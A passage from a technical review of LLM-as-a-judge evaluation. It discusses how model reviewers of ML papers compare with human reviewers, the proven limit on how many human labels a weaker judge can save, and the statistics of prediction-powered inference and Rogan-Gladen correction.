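Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. To prevent inflated scores, they told the model to look for weaknesses as critically as strengths and gave it a reference paper for each possible rating, chosen from papers on which all the human reviewers had agreed. The model still gave higher ratings than the human reviewers did to papers they had rated low, but its ratings of the best papers were closer to theirs. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI research tools, that automated reviews can be "coherent yet lenient".

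Some of this pattern would appear even with an unbiased judge. Papers at the bottom of a human ranking are there partly because their reviewers were unusually harsh. If four reviewers score each paper and each has a reliability of 0.41, their average has a reliability of 0.74. A paper that averaged 2 points below the conference mean should then average about 1.5 points below it with four new reviewers, so an unbiased judge would seem to overrate it by about half a point.

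The same effect should make an unbiased judge seem to underrate the top-rated papers. Zhu and colleagues instead found that GPT-5-mini agreed closely with human reviewers on those papers, so its scores were probably somewhat too high overall.

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, whose comparison appeared in August 2026, show that inflation differs between providers. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each reviewed 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A third of the papers were rejected, a third were accepted as posters, and a third were accepted as oral presentations, an honor that went to only 224 of 13,718 submissions. The median scores were:

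| Decision | Human average | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected | 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.33 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Oral | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Gemini scored papers higher than the human reviewers did in every group, which harsh or generous human reviewers can't explain. GPT-5.4 and Claude differed from the human reviewers only on the oral papers, which they scored lower. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez describe these two models as more critical of the best papers, but an unbiased judge would also score those papers lower than the human reviewers did, because the conference picked them partly for their high human scores.

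All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones. The study reports using 200 accepted and 100 rejected papers, but its test statistics fit a comparison of 100 with 50. If those smaller numbers are right, the AUC was 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude, 0.69 for Gemini and 0.92 for the average human score. The human score has the same unfair advantage as in Jiang and Ng's test, and it averages several reviewers, while each model wrote only one review.

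None of the models gave oral papers significantly higher scores than posters, although human reviewers scored them clearly higher. If there were only 50 papers per group, a modest difference could easily have gone undetected. The scale also made the distinction harder, because reviewers could choose only 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. No model ever gave a 0 or a 10, so each used at most four scores and many papers must have tied.

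A model judge may be right to cluster its scores in the middle of the scale. If its scores correlate with a reviewer's at 0.42, the predictions with the smallest squared error have a standard deviation only 42% as large as that of the reviewer's scores. Forcing the judge to use the whole scale would bring its score distribution closer to the reviewer's but make its predictions less accurate. Scoring in finer increments, or averaging several reviews, would reduce ties without adding that error.

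### Reviewers, decisions and scientific merit

As with the small expert panels, matching one noisy reviewer is a low standard. A judge that meets it could perhaps replace one panel member without making the average score less accurate. Replacing the whole panel would be riskier, because a judge's odd preferences affect every paper at the conference rather than the handful that one human reviews.

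Predicting acceptance is a different task from judging a paper's quality, because acceptance also depends on noise in the review process, the area chair's choices and the number of places available. A model judge can predict well by detecting popular topics or polished writing, if committees reward these. It can also lose accuracy by correctly favoring a good paper that happened to get three harsh reviewers. Accuracy at predicting acceptance therefore can't show whether a judge made better decisions than the committee.

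We can learn little from either result about scientific merit, meaning whether a paper's claims are true and important. Suppose that the reviewers' shared view correlates with merit at 0.5, and a judge's scores correlate with that view at 0.66. If the scores contain no information about merit beyond what is in the reviewers' shared view, they will correlate with merit at 0.33. Without that assumption, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.32 to 0.98, depending on whether the judge's disagreements with reviewers are mistakes or insights. Measuring merit would require a separate reference, such as whether a paper's results replicate.

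The written criticisms suggest that models and people look for different things. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that models more often criticized papers for missing comparisons with existing methods, while people more often raised computing costs. In Zhu and colleagues' study, people put more emphasis on novelty and clear presentation, while GPT-5-mini put more on empirical rigor and technical implementation.

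A model that writes more useful criticism doesn't always score papers more accurately. When Goyal and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the reviews, it gave those by Gemini 3.1 Flash 4.34 out of 10 and those by DeepReviewer-14B, a smaller model trained on peer reviews, 3.89. But DeepReviewer-14B's scores tracked the human rankings slightly better, at 0.36 compared with 0.33.

Developers at CMU call score correlations and agreement on acceptance "shallow proxies", and had scientists assess each criticism in a review instead. On their benchmark of 78 papers, the Stanford system had a precision of 59.8%, compared with 95.5% for their own tool. The size of the gap deserves some caution because they were comparing a competitor's system with their own. But their test does measure whether criticisms are valid, which a correlation of 0.42 cannot do.

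Clear writing may be a fair sign of careful work in human papers, but a language model can write fluently about an experiment that failed. Yamada and colleagues list incorrect implementations and inaccurate citations among the AI Scientist's common failures. The Automated Reviewer receives only the finished manuscript, without the code or experiment logs, so it can't check whether the program did what the paper describes.

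Yamada and colleagues validated the Automated Reviewer on papers written by people, but they use its scores to argue that newer models write better papers. They compared it with outside reviewers on only three AI-written papers, all submitted to an ICLR workshop, where one scored high enough to be accepted. With its normal prompt, the Automated Reviewer rated all three below the bar for a conference. After Yamada and colleagues adjusted the prompt for a workshop, it passed only the paper that the human reviewers had favored. Picking one of the three at random would produce the same result a third of the time.

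## The proof that a weaker judge saves at most half the human labels

A developer who doesn't trust a judge's average score can correct it statistically, using human labels for a sample of the same kind of outputs. This works even if no one knows what causes the judge's bias. But in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) showed that when the judge is weaker than the model it grades, the method saves at most half the human labels that would otherwise be needed.

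### How much bias a given agreement rate allows

The proof covers any evaluation in which each output passes or fails, such as exam questions, safety tests, or comparisons that an answer wins or loses. A model's true score, x, is the share of its outputs that are truly good, which the human labels are assumed to show. Its judge score, y, is the share that the judge passes. Judge bias is the difference between them:

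bias = y − x = (1 − specificity) × (1 − x) − (1 − sensitivity) × x

The first term counts bad outputs that the judge wrongly passes, and the second counts good outputs that it wrongly fails. If the two kinds of mistake are equally common, they cancel and the bias is zero.

If a judge's errors all go in one direction, they don't cancel out. A judge that agrees with people on a share r of outputs is wrong about the other 1 − r, so its bias can be as large as 1 − r. With its 85% agreement on MT-Bench, GPT-4 could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so only a true gap of more than 30 points would guarantee the right ranking. The best models often differ by just a few points, and Dorner and colleagues calculate that ranking them safely based on agreement alone would require an agreement rate above 99%.

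This is a worst case, and real judges' mistakes partly cancel out. The error ratios given earlier for judges of legal research imply that bias was about 13% of the disagreement rate for GPT-5.4 and over half for the Claude and Gemini judges.

### How a weaker judge can reverse a ranking

A judge's bias doesn't affect the ranking if it is the same for every model. But Dorner and colleagues show that the bias can grow more negative as models improve, enough to reverse the ranking.

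Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. The judge scores both models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A matches it on the 80 questions that both got right and the 15 that both got wrong, for a score of 95. Model B matches it on the same 80 and the 5 that both got wrong, for a score of 85. The judge therefore ranks A above B, although A's true score is 85 and B's is 95.

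Each time a model corrects one of the judge's mistakes, it loses a point. For any model that is right wherever the judge is right,

judge score = judge's accuracy + 1 − model's accuracy

The judge's verdicts are also nearly useless for statistical correction here. The judge has a specificity of 0, since it passes every wrong answer after making the same mistake. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a judge can improve sample efficiency by at most a factor of 1.125. In the example with models A and B, it saves less than 1% of the human labels.

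MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, illustrates the problem. GPT-4, which got 84% of the questions right, badly distorted the ranking when it judged Claude Sonnet and two invented models made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. Llama-3-70B, with 79% accuracy, also distorted the ranking of ten leading real models but didn't completely reverse it.

The full reversal requires better models to be right on almost every question the judge gets right. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier research finding that better classifiers mostly meet this condition. The reversal also requires the judge to keep its own answers, but a good argument might lead it to switch. Random mistakes distort the ranking much less. In another MMLU test, a simulated judge that gave the correct label only 60% of the time, and a random wrong one otherwise, left the ranking almost unchanged.

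### Prediction-powered inference

The standard way to remove judge bias is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. Chaganty, Mussman and Liang had proposed essentially the same method in 2018 for older automatic metrics. The judge scores a large sample of N outputs and a smaller random sample of n outputs that people also label. The developer averages the judge's verdicts on the large sample, then subtracts the bias measured on the labelled sample.

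Suppose the judge passes 78% of 10,000 outputs. On 200 other outputs that human reviewers have labeled, the judge passes 80% and the reviewers pass 74%. The judge's estimated bias is 6 points, and subtracting that from 78% gives a corrected score of 72%.

This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, but it can be noisier than the human labels alone. If the human and judge verdicts have the same variance and correlate at 0.35, full correction gives an estimate with about 30% more variance than the plain human average. The solution is to mix the two estimates, giving the corrected one a weight w and the human average a weight 1 − w. The mixture simplifies to

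estimate = human average + w × (judge average on the large sample − judge average on the labelled sample)

In the example, the judge passed 80% of the labelled outputs but 78% of the large sample, which suggests that the labelled outputs were slightly better than usual. The formula therefore lowers the human average from 74% to 72% when w = 1, as in full correction, and to 73% when w = 0.5.

Let h be the human label on an output and g the judge's verdict, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The weight that minimizes the variance is

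w = cov(h, g) / ((1 + n/N) × var(g))

When the judge has scored far more outputs than people have labelled, n/N is close to zero and w is the slope of a regression of human labels on judge verdicts. If the judge's verdicts have no relation to the human labels, w is 0 and the estimate is just the human average. With the ideal weight, the judge can therefore never make the estimate worse. (Developers have to estimate the weight, which adds noise of its own when labels are few.)

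### From correlation to saved labels

The variance of the mixed estimate is

(var(h) − 2w × cov(h, g) + w² × var(g)) / n + w² × var(g) / N

Substituting the ideal weight and making N very large reduces this to

var(h) × (1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's verdicts. The variance of the human average alone is var(h)/n. The sample efficiency factor is the number of times more human labels one would need to match the mixed estimate without a judge, so it can't exceed

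1 / (1 − ρ²)

| Correlation (ρ) | Highest sample efficiency factor | Human labels needed to match 1,000 | A judge near this level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 1.14 | 880 | Best judge of research ideas, Bao and colleagues |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 750 | GPT-4o's average on graded tasks, Bavaresco and colleagues |
| 0.71 | 2.0 | 500 | GPT-4 on MT-Bench, without ties |
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 190 | GPT-5.5 on rubric items, *SkillForgeBench* |

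The formula uses the square of the correlation, so the judge saves few labels until the correlation is high. Cutting the human labels by 90% would require a correlation of about 0.95.

Collecting more judge scores doesn't get around this limit. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) derives the same floor from the statistics of missing data and uses it to plan studies. Suppose a developer wants the precision of 200 human reviews and has a judge with ρ² = 0.70. The developer needs 65 human reviews with 2,000 judge ratings, and 60 with infinitely many. By the same formula, a judge with a correlation of 0.35 (ρ² ≈ 0.12) would reduce the 200 reviews to 178 with 2,000 ratings, and never below 175.

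Noise in the human labels also limits the savings. If a single reviewer's scores have a reliability of 0.40, the factor is at most 1/(1 − 0.40) = 1.67, even for a perfect judge.

For pass/fail scores, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method, however sophisticated, can save more human labels than the simple PPI formula. They use the Cramér-Rao bound, which limits how precise any unbiased estimate can be given the information in the data. The proof applies to methods that use only the two sets of scores, without modelling how they depend on the content of each prompt. In their January 2026 revision, they also state explicitly that the labelled outputs must be a random, independent sample, so the proof does not cover methods that choose which outputs to label.

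The limit also depends on requiring an unbiased estimate. A developer who knew that a judge's bias was the same for a new model as for older ones could use the old labels to help correct the new score. But judges often favor some models over others, as GPT-6 Luna favored Anthropic's systems in Han and Kim's study, so reusing an old correction is risky.

### Why the limit is two

The main theorem adds the condition that the judge's agreement with the human labels is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score. Under this condition, ρ² is at most one half, and the sample efficiency factor is at most 2.

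A judge that passed every output would agree with people at a rate of x, the model's true score. The theorem therefore covers judges that agree with people no more often than this one would. Such a judge can still be informative, because its mistakes may fall on different outputs and leave its verdicts correlated with the human labels.

Consider four judges of a model with 900 good answers and 100 bad ones. All of them make 100 mistakes.

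| What the judge fails | Percent agreement | ρ² | Highest sample efficiency factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 bad answers and 100 good ones | 90% | 0.44 | 1.80 |
| 50 bad answers and 50 good ones | 90% | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 10 bad answers and 10 good ones | 90% | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Nothing | 90% | 0 | 1.00 |

The judge in the top row is the best that the theorem's condition allows. All 800 answers it passes are good, so people learn nothing by checking them. But only half of the 200 answers it fails are bad, and its verdicts don't show which ones.

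Before the judge's verdicts, each answer has a 90% chance of being good, so its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total is 90. Afterwards, only the 200 answers the judge failed are uncertain. Each has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the total is 50. The developer therefore still needs 50/90, or 56%, of the human labels. With 990 good answers and 10 bad ones, the same calculation gives 5/9.9, or just over 50%. The share gets closer to one half as the model's accuracy approaches 100%, but it never falls below one half.

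Dorner and colleagues prove the general result by searching over every possible combination of sensitivity, specificity and true score. Their derivation also gives a slightly tighter limit of twice the model's true score, which is 1.6 for a model with a true score of 80%. If the judge is better than the theorem assumes, the limit rises in proportion. A judge that makes one mistake for every two bad answers from the model could reach a factor of 4.

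The theorem depends on how often the judge's marks agree with the answer key, which can differ from how often the judge's own answers are right. On yes-or-no questions, a judge that marks by its own answers agrees with the key exactly as often as it is right, so the theorem's condition holds whenever the judge is no more accurate than the model. With more than two options, a judge that gets a question wrong can still correctly fail the model's answer if the model chose a different wrong option. A judge slightly less accurate than the model can therefore agree with the key more often than the model is right, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

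The savings also shrink as models improve, even if the judge's error rates don't change. For pass/fail verdicts,

ρ² = J² × x(1 − x) / (y(1 − y))

where J is Youden's J. A judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 has a factor of up to 2.8 for a model with a true score of 50%. The factor falls to 2.5 at a true score of 70%, 1.6 at 90% and 1.3 at 95%. At a high true score, most of the judge's fails are mistakes, because there are few bad answers left to find.

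High agreement doesn't guarantee any savings. If 90% of a model's answers are good and a judge passes a random 90% of them, it agrees with people 82% of the time and has no bias. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are good, so it saves no labels (a factor of 1). The developer can't use the zero bias either, because confirming it takes as many labels as measuring the true score directly.

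The same reasoning applies when most outputs are bad, but the comparison is then with a judge that marks every output as bad. This was the case for the ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 that the Automated Reviewer judged. Its published error rates imply a factor of about 1.16, so correcting its verdicts would save roughly 14% of the conference decisions needed to estimate an acceptance rate.

### What the experiments found

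Dorner and colleagues measured ρ on real benchmarks and calculated the highest factor it allowed. On MMLU, the true score came from the answer key, and the judge marked a model's answer correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3-70B. Their factors stayed below 2 for five of the six models they graded, and were often much lower. The factor was below 2 even when GPT-4 graded Llama-3-70B, a weaker model.

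The exception came when judging Llama-2-7B, a far weaker model, for which the strongest judges exceeded a factor of 2. These judges were right much more often than Llama-2-7B, so the theorem's condition didn't hold. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the factor stayed below 2 even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

Dorner and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments of six models on MT-Bench with the experts' majority vote. The factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. The general correlation bound explains this better than the theorem does. Under that bound, a judge that agrees with people on 85% of evenly split comparisons has a correlation of 0.70 with them, which gives a factor of 1.96. The theorem probably isn't the explanation, because GPT-4's agreement with the experts was higher than most of the models' win rates. Dorner and colleagues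 also excluded ties, which made GPT-4 look better.

Other tests of PPI are consistent with this. Dorner and colleagues report in their review that using PPI with language models rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50% and never doubled it. With the automatic metrics of 2018, the gain was about 10%.

These models are old now, and the measured factors will be different for current ones. The theorem will still apply, because its condition compares the judge with the model it grades. A developer testing a new model that is better than every available judge is in much the same position as one testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4 as the judge in 2024. Halving the number of expert labels would be worthwhile, but a study that needs 1,000 of them would still need at least 500.

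### Easier grading, confidence scores and trained judges

The clearest way around the theorem is to choose a task that is easier to grade than to do, such as one where the judge checks answers against a detailed rubric. The judge's agreement can then be much higher than the model's true score, and only the correlation bound applies. For pass/fail verdicts with a positive kappa, the correlation is at least as high as kappa, so GPT-5.5's kappa of at least 0.90 on *SkillForgeBench* would allow more than a fivefold reduction in human labels. This approach helps less with research ideas and papers, where judges correlated with people at about 0.35 to 0.43.

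Asking the judge for a confidence score instead of a pass or fail also helps, but not enough to overcome the limit. Dorner and colleagues scored each MMLU answer by the probability that the judge, Llama-3.1-405B, assigned to it. This consistently raised the factor, which slightly exceeded 2 for Llama-3-70B, a model 5% less accurate than the judge, but remained below 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was better than the judge.

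A version of the theorem that replaces agreement with "soft agreement" explains why. Soft agreement counts 70% confidence in a good answer as 0.7 of an agreement. If soft agreement after calibration is no higher than the model's true score, PPI again saves at most half the human labels. This version covers only PPI, so another method might do better with confidence scores.

A developer with plenty of data can also train a specialized judge. In Bao and colleagues' study, the best existing judge's accuracy on novelty corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 by the earlier conversion, and their trained biology model's accuracy corresponds to about 0.56. Using the trained model would raise the factor from about 1.13 to 1.46. But training used ratings from thousands of scientists, so it would be worthwhile only if developers reused the judge many times.

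Adding judges helps much less than it would if their errors were independent. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models label three sets of language-inference questions, which ask whether one statement follows from another or how well an explanation fits. They compared the models' votes on each question with the spread of opinion among many people. The full panel matched that spread about as closely as two to four random human labels per question would. They estimated that an unlimited number of similar judges would improve this by only 4% to 6%, because the judges shared many of their errors. Shared errors would also limit how far averaging judges can raise ρ, although the equivalent number of human labels is a different quantity from the sample efficiency factor.

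### Choosing which outputs people label

The proof assumes that people label a random sample. A developer can instead divide the outputs into groups, or strata, and sample each separately. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) combined this with PPI in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. A judge that is weaker overall than the model it evaluates might be stronger in some groups and save more labels there.

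Dorner and colleagues checked this on MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude and Llama-3.1-405B, the factor was higher in most subjects than on MMLU overall, but below 2 in all of them. When Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, the factor exceeded 2 in only six subjects.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler design. They sorted the outputs into ten bins by the judge's score, sampled human labels from each bin in proportion to its size, and averaged the labels without correction. On three datasets of human preferences between answers, the squared error was 1.07 to 1.62 times as large without the bins, depending on the dataset and judge.

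Correction without the bins gave almost exactly the same improvement, a factor of 1.06 to 1.62. With the bins in place, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 3.5%. Binning and correction therefore use mostly the same information, so a developer can't multiply one gain by the other.

The gains were much larger on a task that is easier to grade than to do. Liu and colleagues also studied 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence, using an automatic score for whether the evidence supported the answer. For at least ten of the systems, sampling without bins gave more than twice the squared error of sampling with them.

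Unequal sampling can reduce the error further. The ideal design, called Neyman allocation, takes more labels from groups where human verdicts vary most. Nobody knows that variation in advance, so Liu and colleagues estimated it from the automatic scores. For one of the 19 systems, every answer within each of the five lowest-scoring bins got the same human verdict, so moving labels from those bins to others halved the error. Together, binning and this reallocation cut the error to less than a fifth of what simple random sampling would give.

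For another system, the same rule increased the error by 72%. The scores in its top bin were close to certain, so the rule reduced that bin's labels from 25 to 5, but people accepted only 77% of the answers there. Across all 19 systems, the rule helped 13 and hurt 6.

Gains from this approach have been smaller when a weak model guides the labelling of a stronger one. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to guide the choice of questions for testing a 9-billion-parameter one. On a corrected version of MMLU, 144 labels chosen this way gave the same precision as 200 random ones, a factor of 1.39. Kim calculates that moving human reviews towards the kinds of output that a judge predicts poorly saves at most 12.9% when ρ² is 0.8 for one kind and 0.1 for another, and barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

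## When correcting for judge error adds more noise than it removes

Long before prediction-powered inference (PPI), Rogan and Gladen (1978) published a now-standard correction for estimating how common a disease is from imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same correction for model judges. It removes the judge's bias but magnifies random error. With a weak judge, the corrected score can be less precise than a plain average of the human labels used in the correction.

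### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The earlier formula for a judge's pass rate y, given a model's true score x, shortens to

y = J × x + (1 − specificity)

where J is Youden's J. Solving for x gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

x = (y + specificity − 1) / J

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, so J is 0.60, and it passes 66% of a model's answers. The corrected score is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 60%. This judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out when a model's true score is 75%, so it overrates models below that score and underrates models above it.

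Dividing by J also divides the random error by J. If the judge scores 1,000 answers and passes about half, its pass rate has a standard error of √(0.25/1,000) = 0.016. After correction, the standard error is 0.026 at J = 0.6 and 0.158 at J = 0.1. At J = 0.1, the margin of error is about ±31 percentage points, even if the developer knows the judge's error rates exactly.

In practice, the developer has to estimate those rates from human labels, which adds more error. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score as

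[y(1 − y)/N + (1 − x)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/n₀ + x² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/n₁] / J²

N is the number of answers the judge scored, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of labelled answers that people marked bad and good. Judge verdicts are cheap, so the developer can collect enough of them to make the first term as small as needed, but shrinking the other two terms requires more human labels.

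The table below applies this formula to a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. "Typical error" is the root mean squared error, which includes both bias and random error.

| True score | Typical error of the raw judge | After correction | Human labels alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 4.3 points | 5.4 points | 3.5 points |
| 80% | 12.1 points | 5.3 points | 2.8 points |

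At a true score of 60%, the correction makes the judge's score worse, because the judge's bias was only 4 points. Epidemiologists have long known about this problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 paper in which Greiner showed that the corrected score can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one.

The best argument for correcting anyway is that nobody knows the judge's bias in advance, and a corrected score at least comes with an accurate margin of error. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. For most true pass rates, the 95% interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, while the interval around the corrected rate contained it about 95% of the time.

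The last column of the table shows a bigger problem with the correction. The developer needs those 200 labels to correct the judge, but simply averaging them gives a better estimate in both rows.

### Break-even points against the human labels alone

Some correction methods need a better judge than others before they improve on the human labels alone. Rogan-Gladen and PPI both fit the previous section's formula, which starts with the human average and adds a weight w times the difference between the judge's average on the large sample and its average on the labelled sample.

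Unweighted PPI sets the weight w to 1, and Rogan-Gladen sets it to 1/J, by an identity that Fiedler derives. Weighted PPI, often called PPI++, chooses the w that minimizes the variance, which is J on a balanced task where the judge's two error rates are equal. So as a judge gets worse, Rogan-Gladen increases the weight on its verdicts, while weighted PPI reduces it.

The break-even points follow from a short calculation. On a balanced task with equal error rates, the human labels and the judge's verdicts have the same variance, and their correlation ρ equals J. With unlimited judged answers, the variance of the estimate, as a multiple of the variance of the human average alone, is

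1 − 2wρ + w²

This is below 1 only if w is less than 2ρ. Substituting each method's weight gives:

- for Rogan-Gladen, 1/ρ < 2ρ, so ρ (and therefore J) must exceed √½ = 0.71;
- for unweighted PPI, 1 < 2ρ, so ρ must exceed 0.50;
- for weighted PPI with the ideal weight, ρ < 2ρ, so any positive correlation helps.

A J of 0.71 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 85% each, and a J of 0.50 corresponds to 75% each. Lee and colleagues find the same threshold for Rogan-Gladen when they compare it with human-only evaluation.

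The same formula shows how many human labels each method needs for a margin of error of 5 points. A plain human average needs 384.

| J | Rogan-Gladen | Unweighted PPI | Weighted PPI, ideal weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 38,000 | 691 | 380 |
| 0.35 | 2,750 | 499 | 337 |
| 0.50 | 1,150 | 384 | 288 |
| 0.71 | 384 | 225 | 192 |
| 0.90 | 90 | 77 | 73 |

The choice of method hardly matters when the judge is excellent, but with a judge near the level Bao and colleagues found for research ideas, Rogan-Gladen would need about seven times as many labels as a method that uses no judge.

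The threshold for Rogan-Gladen also holds on unbalanced tasks and with unequal error rates if it is stated as ρ² > ½, because Lee and colleagues' variance formula simplifies to (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times the variance of the human average. Dorner and colleagues' theorem often applies when the judge is weaker than the model it grades. Wherever it applies, ρ² is at most ½, so Rogan-Gladen cannot beat a plain average of the same number of human labels.

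Lee and colleagues tested seven judges against their threshold, using Chatbot Arena votes comparing answers from Alpaca-13B, an old and weak model, with those from other models. None met it, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met the threshold when judging GPT-4's win rate, which suggests that the task can matter more than the judge.

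Model judges of research are far below the threshold. The Automated Reviewer's error rates on the older ICLR papers imply a ρ² of about 0.14, so estimating an acceptance rate to a given precision would take about six times as many conference decisions with Rogan-Gladen as with a direct count.

Grades on a scale have the same problem. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six possible recommendations and a judge that overused the middle ones. The judge rated 312 papers "weak accept" on average, when the true number was 250. Correcting it with 200 human labels reduced the average to 265. But the corrected count had a standard deviation of about 37 papers between runs, based on their standard errors, while the 200 human labels alone would give about 31.

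### What it costs to estimate the weight

Weighted PPI has no break-even point only if the developer already knows the ideal weight. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out what happens when the developer has to estimate it from the same few labels. For normally distributed scores and unlimited judged answers, the method beats the human average only if the correlation exceeds

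1 / √(n − 2)

where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.21 with 25 labels and 0.10 with 100.

A more careful version splits the labels in half and uses each half to set the weight for the other. Each weight then depends on half as many labels, so the thresholds rise to 0.31 and 0.14. Mani and colleagues also derive an exact formula that doesn't assume normal scores. For a balanced pass/fail task, it gives almost the same thresholds, 0.28 and 0.14.

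By their formula, if the judge's scores are unrelated to the human labels, the simple version increases the variance by only 4% with 25 labels and 1% with 100. A judge with a correlation of 0.35 would reduce the variance by 8% with 25 labels and 11% with 100, compared with 12% if the ideal weight were known. Weighted PPI is therefore a reasonable default for anyone with 100 labels or more, though it won't reduce the variance much if the judge is weak.

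Real data can require more labels than the normal formula predicts. Mani and colleagues tested the method on protein data, where AlphaFold's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. The formula predicts that the simple version should help with four labels and the split version with eight. In the experiment, the simple version began to help at 10 labels and the split version at 20.

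The margin of error is a more serious concern. The usual variance formula for the simple version treats the estimated weight as if it were exact, so it always gives a narrower interval than the same formula for the human labels alone, even when the judge's verdicts are random. A narrower interval is therefore not evidence that the judge helped. On the protein data with 20 labels, the interval contained the true average only 87% of the time. Splitting the labels fixed this, with coverage about as good as for a plain human average.

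### Results on Arena votes

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods in theory and then on real votes. They proved that, for pass/fail verdicts and large samples, weighted PPI and maximum likelihood (which fits the true score and the judge's error rates together) are as precise as any method of this kind can be. Unweighted PPI is less precise, and Rogan-Gladen is the least precise for any imperfect judge. In their simulations with J = 0.2, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from weighted PPI.

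For the test on real data, Chen and colleagues used 414 to 494 votes on each of three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges. A random 10% of the votes served as human labels, and the judges' J on those labels ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The team repeated the estimates over 1,000 random splits, with intervals meant to contain the true win rate 90% of the time.

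| Method | Average width of the interval |
| --- | --- |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 points |
| Unweighted PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| Weighted PPI and maximum likelihood | 27 to 30 points |

The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but only because they covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

Chen and colleagues emphasize that the best intervals were about a third as wide as Rogan-Gladen's, but they didn't compare those intervals with one from a plain average of the 41 to 49 human labels in each split. The 90% interval for that average would, by calculation, be at most 24 to 26 points wide, so even the best methods seem to have gained nothing from these judges. Theory predicts only a small gain at this level of J, and the noise from estimating everything with so few labels could easily outweigh it.

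Lee and colleagues tested whether correction helps rank models. They used Arena votes on six models from 2023, with GPT-4 at the top and LLaMA-13B at the bottom. Over 100 random splits, they counted how often the estimated ranking exactly matched the ranking from all the human votes.

| Judge | Share of votes used as human labels | Raw judge | After Rogan-Gladen correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
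| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores were biased but usually ranked the models correctly. Correcting them added enough noise to cut the success rate nearly in half, until Lee and colleagues used four times as many labels. The raw judge did worse in the last row because fewer votes were left to test it on. The other two judges' errors changed the models' order, so correction helped.

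A single correction can't have produced these changes. If Lee and colleagues had used the same sensitivity and specificity for all six models, the formula would have rescaled every score in the same way and left the ranking as it was. Correction can fix a ranking only if it uses separate error rates for each model, which requires labels for each model.

### Reusing old labels on new outputs

Lee and colleagues have a good reply to the case against Rogan-Gladen. The comparisons so far assume that the human labels come from the same population as the answers being tested, but a developer often labels one set of answers in advance and keeps using it as new answers arrive. The average of the old human labels may then be a precise estimate of the quality of the old answers rather than the new ones.

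Consider the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. People labelled an old batch of answers and found 75% of them good. In a new, unlabelled batch, only 50% are good, and the judge's pass rate falls from 75% to 60%. With large samples, the methods give these estimates for the new batch:

| Method | Estimate for the new batch |
| --- | --- |
| Old human average | 75% |
| Weighted PPI | 66% |
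| Unweighted PPI | 60% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 50% |

Only the Rogan-Gladen estimate is right, because it relies on the judge's error rates, which didn't change, while the others also rely on the share of good answers in the old batch. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the new batch was always 50% good and the labelled batch was anywhere from 25% to 75% good.

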